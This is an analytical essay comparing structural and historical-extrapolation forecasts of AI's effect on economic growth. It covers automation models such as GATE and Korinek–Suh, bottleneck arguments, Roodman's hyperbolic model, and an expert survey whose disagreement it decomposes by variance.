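With θ at −1, machines that do 60% of production tasks would also have to do more than 80% of research tasks. If they did 80% of production tasks, doing 40% of research tasks would be enough. Automating ordinary production can therefore make up for slow progress in automating science.

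Infinite output is impossible, and Korinek and Suh expect shortages of land, minerals or energy to limit growth. Their condition for infinite output is also too easy to meet, because they derive it with an elasticity of exactly 1. Their 18% scenario uses 0.5, and at that value the remaining human researchers would hold back progress much more.

### Epoch's GATE model

GATE describes in more detail how spending on AI turns into automation. Investment buys chips, better chip designs and better AI software. Together these determine the amount of effective computing power, which is split between training new systems and running them as "digital workers". Larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment.

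Output follows a standard formula,

Y = A × K^0.35 × T^0.65,

where T combines all labour tasks, whether people or AI systems do them, with an elasticity of about 0.6. Software improves according to

growth rate of S = c × R^λ ÷ S^φ.

S is the useful computing that software gets from each unit of hardware, R is research spending and c is a constant. By default, λ is 0.14 and φ is 0.32, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 20%. Hardware follows the same kind of equation, but each doubling slows progress by only 5%. Even so, software initially improves by 70% a year and hardware by 27.5%, so a dollar buys more than twice as much effective computing after a year. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, a dollar always buys the same amount of machinery, which helps explain why growth can reach higher rates in GATE.

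As in the simpler model, the date of full automation is an input. By default, AI can do every task once a training run uses 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times as much effective computing as the largest run at the start of the simulation. *GATE* takes this figure from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million.

With the default settings, world growth reaches 23% in 2027, a result Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Growth can pass 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. They add three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who cannot change tasks. Even with these obstacles, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

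The best reason to doubt GATE is its investment figure. Its imaginary planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, over a hundred times the $200 billion that the model's starting data give for spending on computing in 2024. Adding the investors' doubts and the developers' limited returns lowers initial spending on AI from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they accept that investors may see problems the model leaves out.

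Some of GATE's simplifications make growth too fast and others make it too slow. AI in the model can replace a plumber without a robot, as *GATE* acknowledges, which speeds growth up. Growth is too slow in that general technology stays constant, so AI contributes nothing to medicine, materials or any other science outside computing. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and considers the broad dynamics more reliable than the numbers. In remarks quoted by Cunningham, lead author Ege Erdil says he does not personally forecast the headline 30% growth. He expects growth of that kind to take longer and mentions uncertainty about the model itself.

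### The last tasks left to people

The main objection to these forecasts is that the slowest task, which economists call a bottleneck or weak link, limits everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

If machines are so plentiful that the tasks they can do cost nothing, the tasks still left to people set a ceiling on output. The table shows the size of the effect by giving this ceiling as a multiple of what people could produce without machines, assuming that workers move freely to the remaining tasks.

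| Share of tasks machines can do | Ceiling with fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Ceiling with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Automating the last tasks raises the ceiling far more than automating the earlier ones. Suppose people start with 39% of tasks and lose them in equal steps over 20 years, as in the baseline AGI scenario. With σ at 0.5, the first year's step raises the ceiling by 11%. The nineteenth year's step halves the share of tasks people still do and quadruples the ceiling. An economy on this path could look fairly ordinary for the first decade.

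Growth can still be explosive for a while despite a bottleneck, though. A fourfold rise in output equals ten years of growth at 15%, and in the table this can happen while humans still do half of all tasks. The constraint is the time needed to build that many machines.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that at the level of tasks, the productivity of US capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation accounts for around half of past economic growth, according to a summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). So rapidly improving machines have been taking over tasks for decades without a growth explosion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that when Jones and Tonetti project this process forward in a model with weak links in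 both production and research, output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

A gain of 4% by 2040 is about 0.3 points a year, close to what Acemoglu's formula gives with moderately updated inputs. A model can therefore include an eventual growth explosion and still support a low forecast for the next decade. Faster automation leads to much higher forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's most rapid scenario, where something like Moore's law (the steady doubling of computer performance) applies everywhere, growth is 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly from expecting automation to come sooner.

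Potlogea and Ho reply that bottlenecks were weaker in GATE than they had expected, since growth accelerated long before full automation. But high growth at a given level of automation can be temporary. If AI could do 30% of tasks and that share never rose, GATE's formula would cap output at about 2.5 times what people alone could produce, even after all other capital had adjusted. Output growing at 20% a year would reach that cap in about five years. Rapid growth continues in GATE because the share of tasks AI can do keeps rising, so it is evidence of fast automation as much as of weak bottlenecks.

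The disagreement also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured under anything like these conditions. GATE's default comes from studies of the whole economy that put it between 0.45 and 0.87. If machines did half of all tasks at no cost, the ceiling on output would be 3.5 times the level without machines for an elasticity of 0.45, and over 200 times for 0.87. These studies describe economies in which most tasks still needed people, and substitution might be easier or harder once most tasks cost almost nothing.

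### Conditions for an explosion

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, does not rely on the elasticity of substitution, and instead separates bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing, and concludes that the economy will eventually automate all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. The economy could then grow as fast as its computing does, even if people still work as therapists or actors, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. The argument is convincing about where such an economy ends up, but it depends on the assumption about AI's capabilities and gives no date.

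Even after full automation, some other input becomes scarce. In the framework of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the slowest-growing essential input is then physical capital, such as computers and robots. Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can produce, such as minerals, with a 10% share of income. In their model, capital then approaches a fixed level, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves.

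Automating AI research might be a faster route. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce builds better systems. In GATE's software equation, if AI does all the research, the amount of research rises in proportion to software efficiency, S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−φ), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than φ.

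The default values, 0.14 and 0.32, fail this test. But GATE's λ measures the effect of spending more money, and the underlying estimate for adding researchers is 0.4, which passes. AI researchers might count fully as extra researchers, but they also need computing for experiments and data for training, and neither grows just because software improves. If research labour had only half the effect, λ would be 0.2 and the loop would fade. The 0.4 estimate is also weakly supported, since it comes from the development of a chess program, Stockfish, chosen because its data were the best available.

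Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study feedback between fields of research in a 2026 working paper, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) says that the conditions Davidson identifies are demanding. Whether they hold is still an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two measurements for future research: the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when the wider economy feeds back into AI, and the returns to research when growth is not steady.

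### The missing probability

None of these models estimates the probability that AI will take over nearly all tasks by a particular date. Korinek and Suh assume that this takes either 20 years or 5, GATE assumes how much computing it requires, and Restrepo assumes that the technology exists.

The growth rate must also match the planning period. Korinek and Suh prove that output must lie between two paths, one in which the capital stock never grows and one in which it adjusts immediately to its most profitable level. For the 20-year scenario, those limits imply that growth averages between 2.7% and 13% a year over the first ten years. If people kept saving 26% of output, growth would average about 5%. A rate of 18% is therefore too high for a ten-year forecast, even for a planner certain of full automation in 20 years.

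If the 20-year scenario had a 10% chance (an invented figure) and growth were otherwise 2%, expected growth over the decade would be 2.3% if the scenario produced 5% growth and 3.6% if it produced 18%. The scenario's probability has to come from outside the model, for example from expert surveys, before anyone can pool the result with other forecasts.

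## Structural models versus extrapolation from history

Acemoglu's formula and GATE are structural models, which derive growth from explicit assumptions about production, choice and technology. A forecaster who doubts the assumptions behind full automation can instead use a reduced-form forecast, which extends a pattern in past data without modelling its cause.

Haile (2021) explains in *Structural vs. Reduced Form* that the textbook meaning of "reduced form" is narrower. A structural model of a market has one equation for what buyers want at each price and another for what sellers charge. Solving the two together gives the reduced form, in which the price depends only on outside influences such as wages and buyers' incomes. The reduced form correctly predicts the price when wages rise, but only while the market works as before. If the main sellers merge, wages may affect the price differently.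 Haile considers most current uses of the term wrong or incoherent, but the looser sense is common.

### Why past patterns break

The best-known reason to distrust extrapolation comes from Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. The large forecasting models of the time had the form

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, behaviour, chance),

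where "behaviour" stands for numbers such as the share of extra income that people spend. Economists estimated these numbers from past data, then changed the policy and read off the result. Lucas objected that people act on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour too. For example, the models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, though, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears.

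A model that forecasts well over short periods may not do so over long ones. Lucas noted that forecasters kept their models accurate by re-estimating them often and correcting for recent errors. If behaviour drifts slightly each year, such corrections are enough for next year's forecast, but errors over longer periods can be very large. Lucas mentions technological change as another source of drift. An economist who has predicted US growth well for twenty years therefore has little evidence about an economy in which AI does much of the work. Forecasting something without precedent requires knowledge of causes. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) counts this point among the main contributions of twentieth-century econometrics.

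In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) recounts a famous case of a broken pattern in population forecasting. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. For most of history, more output had meant more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the end of this link in developed countries to about 1880, when families began having fewer children as incomes rose. World population growth was still speeding up in 1960, so the fitted curve did not show the coming slowdown.

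### Low, moderate and explosive forecasts of both kinds

Structural models and extrapolations both produce forecasts across the whole range.

| Forecast | Structural model | Reduced-form forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Acemoglu: 0.07 points a year of extra TFP growth | US income per person keeps growing at about 2% a year |
| Moderate | Filippucci and colleagues, 2024: 0.25–0.6 points of extra TFP growth | Aghion and Bunel: 0.8–1.3 points of extra labour productivity growth |
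| Explosive | Korinek and Suh: 18% a year after full automation | Roodman: world output becomes infinite around 2047 |

The structural forecasts differ because they assume different things about AI, while the reduced-form forecasts differ mainly in which stretch of history they extend. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over transformative AI depend largely on beliefs about the history of technology, including the right time frame, and much less on technical facts. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected technological progress to become practically infinite by 2025. Their argument fits the extrapolations well but the structural models less well, because experience can show whether AI can do a given job.

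### Steady growth since 1870

US income per person has grown by an average of 1.8% a year since 1870, according to Davidson. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without a lasting change in the trend. Extending the trend means treating AI as another technology of the kind that has kept growth near 2%. A planner who uses this trend as a baseline should hesitate before adding an electricity-sized boost, since the trend already includes electricity's effect on growth.

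Without AI, growth could also fall below its past trend, so 2% may be too high for a long forecast. Davidson gives about 75% weight to theories in which a growing number of researchers kept growth steady while new ideas became harder to find. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, so the number of researchers would probably grow more slowly too, and income growth would fall. Some past growth also came from changes that cannot be repeated, such as women entering the workforce.

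### Electricity and information technology

Aghion and Bunel compare productivity growth before and during two earlier waves of technology. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, a gain of 1.3 points that they attribute to electricity. In the US, growth rose from 1.4% in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, a gain of 0.8 points from information technology. They assume that AI will raise growth by a similar amount over the next decade.

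The result depends on the comparison period. Growth fell to 1.4% in Europe after the first wave and to 1.0% in the US after the second. The gains are 1.7 and 1.2 percentage points when measured against those later years. The later years include the Depression and the financial crisis, so the earlier years are probably the better comparison. But cars and recovery from war also affected growth in the 1920s, so a simple difference between periods doesn't isolate the effect of electricity.

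Timing matters even more for a ten-year forecast. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with similar machines side by side along one central shaft. The gains came about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let each machine run by itself and engineers could rearrange the floor into an assembly line. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which puts AI's gains in the 2020s. Counting from the language models of the early 2020s would put them in the 2050s. According to Cunningham, Goldman Sachs' economists use a lag of about twenty years, by which time around half of businesses have adopted the technology. Counted from the early 2020s, even this shorter lag would leave most of the boost outside a ten-year planning range.

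The size of the extrapolated productivity gain depends on the country. OFCE (2024), a French economic research institute, found that between 1995 and 2019, US sectors that invested heavily in information technology gained 22.3 percentage points more in productivity than the average sector. The French figure was 14.3. If AI followed the same ratio, a US gain of 0.8 points a year would be about 0.5 in France. Jonathan Haskel's estimates for the US and Europe, in the MS2Discovery abstract, extend recent trends in investment in software, research and other intangible assets. This method doesn't require deciding which older technology AI resembles, but it does require assuming that AI will spread much as software has.

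The deeper weakness is that the comparison uses only two cases, electricity and computers, which economists remember because they had large effects. A technology that disappointed would not appear in the comparison. Two successes can show that a gain of about one point has happened before, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that AI will repeat it.

### Ten thousand years of growth

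Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year produced $1.6 billion. By 2019, world output was $73.6 trillion in the same 1990 dollars. Leaving out chance events, his model is

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B.

The growth rate is constant if B is zero and rises with the size of the economy if B is above zero. Commenting on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman puts B at about 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

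The formula has some basis in economic theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest that output and add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If the next generation invests this larger output in the same way, each input rises by 4 units, to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase after the first generation's fourfold one.

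When Roodman's model includes random shocks, its median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. That range assumes the model is correct. Under the same assumption, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69, which no evidence about human history could justify. The model also fits some periods poorly. When it is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Growth since 1990 has also been slower than the model's central forecasts.

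Recent growth makes a large difference to the date. Without random shocks, the number of years until infinite output is

1 ÷ (B × current growth rate).

Davidson reports that the model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, which gives 26 years, or 2046. Actual growth was about 3%, which gives 61 years, or 2081. Davidson built a version that ties future growth to recent growth, which moves the median date for growth above 30% from 2043 to 2082.

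The two versions differ much less over the next decade. Roodman's gives about a 10% chance of growth above 30% before 2034, and Davidson's gives the same chance before 2035. Giving less weight to old data moves that date to 2040. The data end in 2019, and the years of ordinary growth since then would lower the near-term chances further.

The starting date of the data matters too. Davidson fitted Roodman's model to shorter and shorter series. The model puts the chance of growth above 30% by 2100 at more than half if the data begin in 1300 or earlier, but not if they begin in 1600. In the richest countries, data from about 1900 onwards show hardly any acceleration.

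### Doubts about the ancient data

Garfinkel examined the sources behind such series and found most of them extremely unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer's widely used estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concludes that one jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a gradual acceleration over millennia.

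Errors in the old figures hardly change the forecast. Davidson reports that when Roodman moved every data point to the top or bottom of its likely range, the median date shifted by less than five years. This offers only limited reassurance, because the model produces an explosion from almost any series in which growth was once far below today's rate. The data matter more for deciding whether the model is right.

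In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. But he argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with several separate growth periods ought to fit better because it has more adjustable numbers. That is a fair point against several periods, but a single slow jump between 1500 and 1900 would also look like acceleration in those data.

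A forecast based on past jumps in growth can still be explosive. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of growth modes, with farming and industry each bringing a much faster one. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that this reading implies slower growth than Roodman's model while the current mode lasts, and then perhaps a sudden move to a much faster one. By Hanson's extrapolation, output in the next mode would double in days or weeks. So few jumps have occurred that their timing and size are very weak evidence about the next one.

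### Structural models outside ordinary conditions

A structural model avoids the Lucas critique only if it represents the causes correctly and its parameters stay the same when conditions change. The econometrician Michael Keane argues that all econometric work depends heavily on prior assumptions, and that structural models mainly make theirs easier to see.

Some structural models themselves rely on extrapolation. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate that the economist chooses. Roodman points out that this builds steady growth into the result. Davidson found the same assumption in most of the published projections to 2100 that he reviewed. Models meant to explain steady growth usually work only if one parameter has an exact value; otherwise, growth explodes or dies away. Theory therefore gives the 2% forecast less support than its long use suggests.

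The explosive models have a similar problem with measurement. They depend on the untested elasticity of substitution between tasks and on how quickly research gets harder, and estimates of the latter vary widely. In the figures Davidson cites, if research effort stays the same, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate by almost 90% in the whole US economy but by only 13% in computer hardware. Both figures come from periods when people did nearly all the research.

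### Disagreements about parameters and about mechanisms

Combining forecasts makes sense when they differ over the value of an input. Acemoglu estimates that AI pays for itself in 23% of exposed tasks, while Aghion and Bunel put the share at 50%. With Acemoglu's other inputs, the first figure gives a ten-year TFP gain of 0.7% and the second gives 1.5%. A share halfway between them gives 1.1%, which someone who believes either figure could accept as quite possible.

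In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, growth settles at 18% if human work has a maximum complexity and stays near 2% if it doesn't. Giving the two cases equal probability produces an average of 10%, but a long-term plan built on that rate would be badly wrong in either case.

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to check whether changing one model's inputs can reproduce the other's result. If AI could profitably help with every task in the economy, Acemoglu's saving of 15.4% per task would raise TFP by 15.4% over ten years, or about 1.4 points a year. Higher adoption cannot produce explosive growth in his formula because nothing in it turns extra output into extra workers. GATE includes that feedback loop, but a user can delay it beyond the planning period by raising the computing power that full automation requires.

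Jones and Tonetti's low forecast comes from a model that includes the mechanism for explosive growth. Their forecast differs from GATE's mostly in speed and the strength of bottlenecks, so values between the two describe possible economies. Blending these two forecasts is easier to defend than blending GATE's with Acemoglu's, even though Acemoglu's is about as low as Jones and Tonetti's.

When the mechanism is in dispute, a planner can forecast each case separately and then estimate how likely each one is. Davidson does this for the whole century. He trusts the faster projections if AI can replace human workers and the steady trend if it cannot. In 2021, he put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if it did at more than one in three. Together, these give a chance of more than 10%. A reader who disagrees with one estimate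 can change it and keep the other.

The two cases are harder to separate over ten years, because growth takes time to speed up. Seven years at 2% followed by three at 18% average 6.6% a year. A middle figure can be a sensible forecast of a late acceleration, but a planner should know whether it came from such a path or from averaging 2% with a much higher rate. On the late-acceleration path, budgets for the first seven years would be the same as with no acceleration.

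Averaging forecasts fails when one of the models has no upper limit. In his comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman points out that the expected value of future output in his model is infinite, so giving it any weight alongside a conventional forecast makes the average infinite too. A planner could cap output at some physical limit, but the average would then depend mostly on the cap.

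## What surveyed experts disagree about

Davidson's two-step forecast requires a probability that advanced AI arrives and a growth rate if it does. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues asked for both in a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average.

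Respondents gave an overall forecast of US growth that reflected whatever they expected of AI. They also forecast growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, and gave each scenario a probability. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios don't specify adoption, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use these capabilities.

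### The growth forecasts

The table gives the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecast of annual GDP growth over 2025–2029.

| Scenario | Probability | Growth | Probability × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 1.23 |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 0.46 |
| Sum | 100% | | 2.47 |

The sum is almost the same as the economists' outright median of 2.5%. Medians don't have to add up this way, so the match suggests that the group answered consistently. A planner can also recalculate the sum with other probabilities. If the chance of rapid progress were 50% and the other two chances shrank in proportion, the sum would rise only to 2.8%.

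The economists' forecast of 2.0% growth under slow progress matches the usual official and private forecast, so they add about half a point a year for the chance that AI does better. That half point is near the bottom of the OECD team's 2024 range for labour productivity. The economists expect TFP growth to rise from about 1.0% now to 1.2% in 2025–2029 and 1.5% in 2045–2049.

The other groups gave similar answers for the 2020s and higher ones for the 2040s.

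| Group | Average chance of rapid AI | 2025–2029, outright | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, outright | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

### Splitting up the variance

People could disagree about growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. They fitted a bell curve to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles that each person gave for growth. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one because they had asked for these percentiles only under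 rapid progress and without assuming a scenario.

Two imaginary forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid AI a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points with rapid AI and 0.6 without it.

If we pick A or B at random and draw an outcome from that person's forecast, rapid AI comes up a quarter of the time. Four-fifths of those cases come from A, so average growth with rapid AI is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. Without rapid AI, the average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap is 5.36 percentage points.

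| Part of the variance | Calculation for A and B | Share for A and B | Share for economists, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19 | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74 | 78% | 4.9% |
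| Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI | 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65 | 11% | 0.3% |

In the second row, 0.64 and 0.04 measure how far A's and B's growth forecasts are from their joint average in each scenario. In the third row, 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9. In the last row, 0.15 is how far each person's probability is from the average of 0.25.

Whether rapid AI arrives makes hardly any difference to the real economists' forecasts, unlike those of A and B, which depend on it almost entirely. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, much of which would exist without AI. Learning that progress would be slow or moderate would reduce the standard deviation of growth only from 1.49 points to 1.36. Of the disagreement between economists, 98% is about growth within a scenario. The two between-scenario parts make up about 5% of the total variance, and nearly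 all of that is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, not disagreement about AI.

### What the 0.3% measures

The economists do disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The disagreement adds so little to the variance because of how the last row works:

disagreement about pace = variance of the probabilities × (growth with rapid AI − growth without it)².

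The published shares imply a gap of only about one percentage point between the economists' growth forecasts with and without rapid AI. All else equal, a gap of about seven points would make disagreement about pace as important as disagreement within scenarios. In Korinek and Suh's model, the gap is about 16 points. The 0.3% therefore partly reflects the economists' view that even rapid AI would change growth little before 2030.

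Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace. This matters little for growth, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation from the spread of their probabilities suggests that separating the scenarios would add one or two percentage points to the 0.3%, still far below 16.1%.

Two simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid AI an above-median chance forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two sets of forecasts overlap heavily. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also gave a shorter version to a separate panel in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid AI a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey, but the median unconditional growth forecast for 2025–2029 was again 2.5%.

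The dates weaken the result more than the arithmetic does. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the end of 2029. Someone who expected growth to explode as soon as AI reached the rapid scenario could still forecast ordinary growth for those years. The 2045–2049 forecast has the opposite problem, because two people who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may imagine very different AI fifteen years later. Any difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about economics, even if it comes from what they expect of AI in the 2030s. This makes the shares for 2045–2049 harder to interpret, although they are nearly the same as for the earlier period, with 19.4% for disagreement within scenarios and 0.3% for disagreement about pace.

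Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also interpret the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines mental work with robotics, and one person may read "rapid" as barely passing the threshold while another imagines AI far beyond it. They think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. This pattern is reassuring for the 2020s but is weak evidence about the 2040s.

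Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to similar scenarios in the institute's other panel because respondents could not choose "none of these". Someone who expected AI to stall had to pick the slow scenario, which already assumes considerable progress. For growth forecasts, the lack of a stall option probably matters less than the lack of an option for AI far beyond the rapid scenario. A stall would lower the 2.0% forecast only slightly, while AI that advanced could change growth completely.

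### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Karger and colleagues present their result as a reply to Cunningham, who compared published forecasts and concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how quickly AI will improve, and less over its current effect on the economy, the speed of adoption, and how well AI's services can replace those of people. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists five research needs, three of which are for better theories, measurements and models of what AI can do.

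The published estimates largely support him, since none of the low ones is a forecast of what highly capable AI would do. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while in Korinek and Suh's model it eventually does all of them. Goldman Sachs' economists left out outdoor and physical work because they did not consider robots. The IMF economists who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe stopped at five years because the method does not capture larger changes over longer periods.

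But the economists surveyed still forecast growth of 3.5% for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, where AI is better than people at most tasks by 2030 and firms then have fifteen years to adopt it. GATE produces 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks, even with extra obstacles added. Different assumptions about AI cannot easily explain a gap that large, so it has to come mostly from adoption and bottlenecks, the economic questions that Cunningham plays down. He seems right about why the published models differ, but the survey gives good reason to think that many economists would reject the high forecasts even if they accepted the assumptions about AI.

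It is also possible that they accepted those assumptions without thinking through what they imply. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. Now that he has, he thinks that it might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. An economist who has not asked that question might tick "rapid" and then forecast the effects of a good software product. If many respondents did this, some of the 16.1% is really disagreement about AI.

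### Who answered and which answers counted

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, about 3%. They later removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. Only two of the remaining economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, and only 35% were based in North America, although the questions were about the US. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results, but weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who answer and people who don't.

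The researchers drew up a list of about 2,200 people in the AI industry, including duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, suggests that those who expected the least from AI may have been the most willing to take time off from work. The payment of $100 an hour may not have tempted well-paid engineers either. But low response cannot explain why the superforecasters also expect 2.5%, because 38 of the 54 invited took part.

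Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. This anchoring could affect every group. Growth averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and the outright medians for 2025–2029 are all 2.4% or 2.5%. The economists' slow-scenario median of 2.0% is some evidence against anchoring on 2.4%. The outright forecast for 2045–2049 seems more suspect, because two official forecasts put growth in that period at 1.3% and 1.6%, both below even the economists' slow-scenario median. Anchoring may therefore have raised some answers as well as lowered others.

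Two steps in processing the answers affect the variance but not the medians in the tables. The first capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions, so an economist who expects 30% growth counts the same as one who expects 10%. This cap kept a few extreme answers from dominating the result. Without it, both kinds of disagreement would have been larger. The cap also limits how far growth with rapid AI can rise above growth without it, and the variance from disagreement about pace depends on this gap.

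The researchers also excluded incoherent answers from the variance calculation, which removed 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question. For example, someone might give rapid AI a 50% chance, expect 6% growth with it, and forecast 3% growth overall with a standard deviation of 1 point. Growth without rapid AI must then average 0%. But an even chance of 6% or 0% growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the overall forecast is too narrow. This mistake is easier to make when someone gives rapid AI a high probability. Excluding such answers may therefore have removed some of the people who most expected rapid progress, and so some of the disagreement about pace.

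### Why no group's median is near explosive growth

The highest median in the survey is the AI experts' 5.3%, about a third of the 15% threshold for explosive growth. The unconditional medians were very unlikely to reach that threshold because every group gives rapid AI less than a 20% chance, and a median can leave out a boom or a disaster completely if its probability is well below half. For example, an economist might give rapid AI a 14% chance, be certain that it would bring 18% growth, and expect about 2.3% otherwise. Expected growth would then be 4.5%, but the median would still be below 3%.

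The medians under rapid AI are better evidence. The economists explained them in writing, most often by citing slow adoption. They pointed to how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread, and to the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. In the institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists doubt that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so. Others expect an ageing population, trade wars or political unrest to offset part of the gain. Some think rapid AI would lead many people to stop working, which would reduce GDP.

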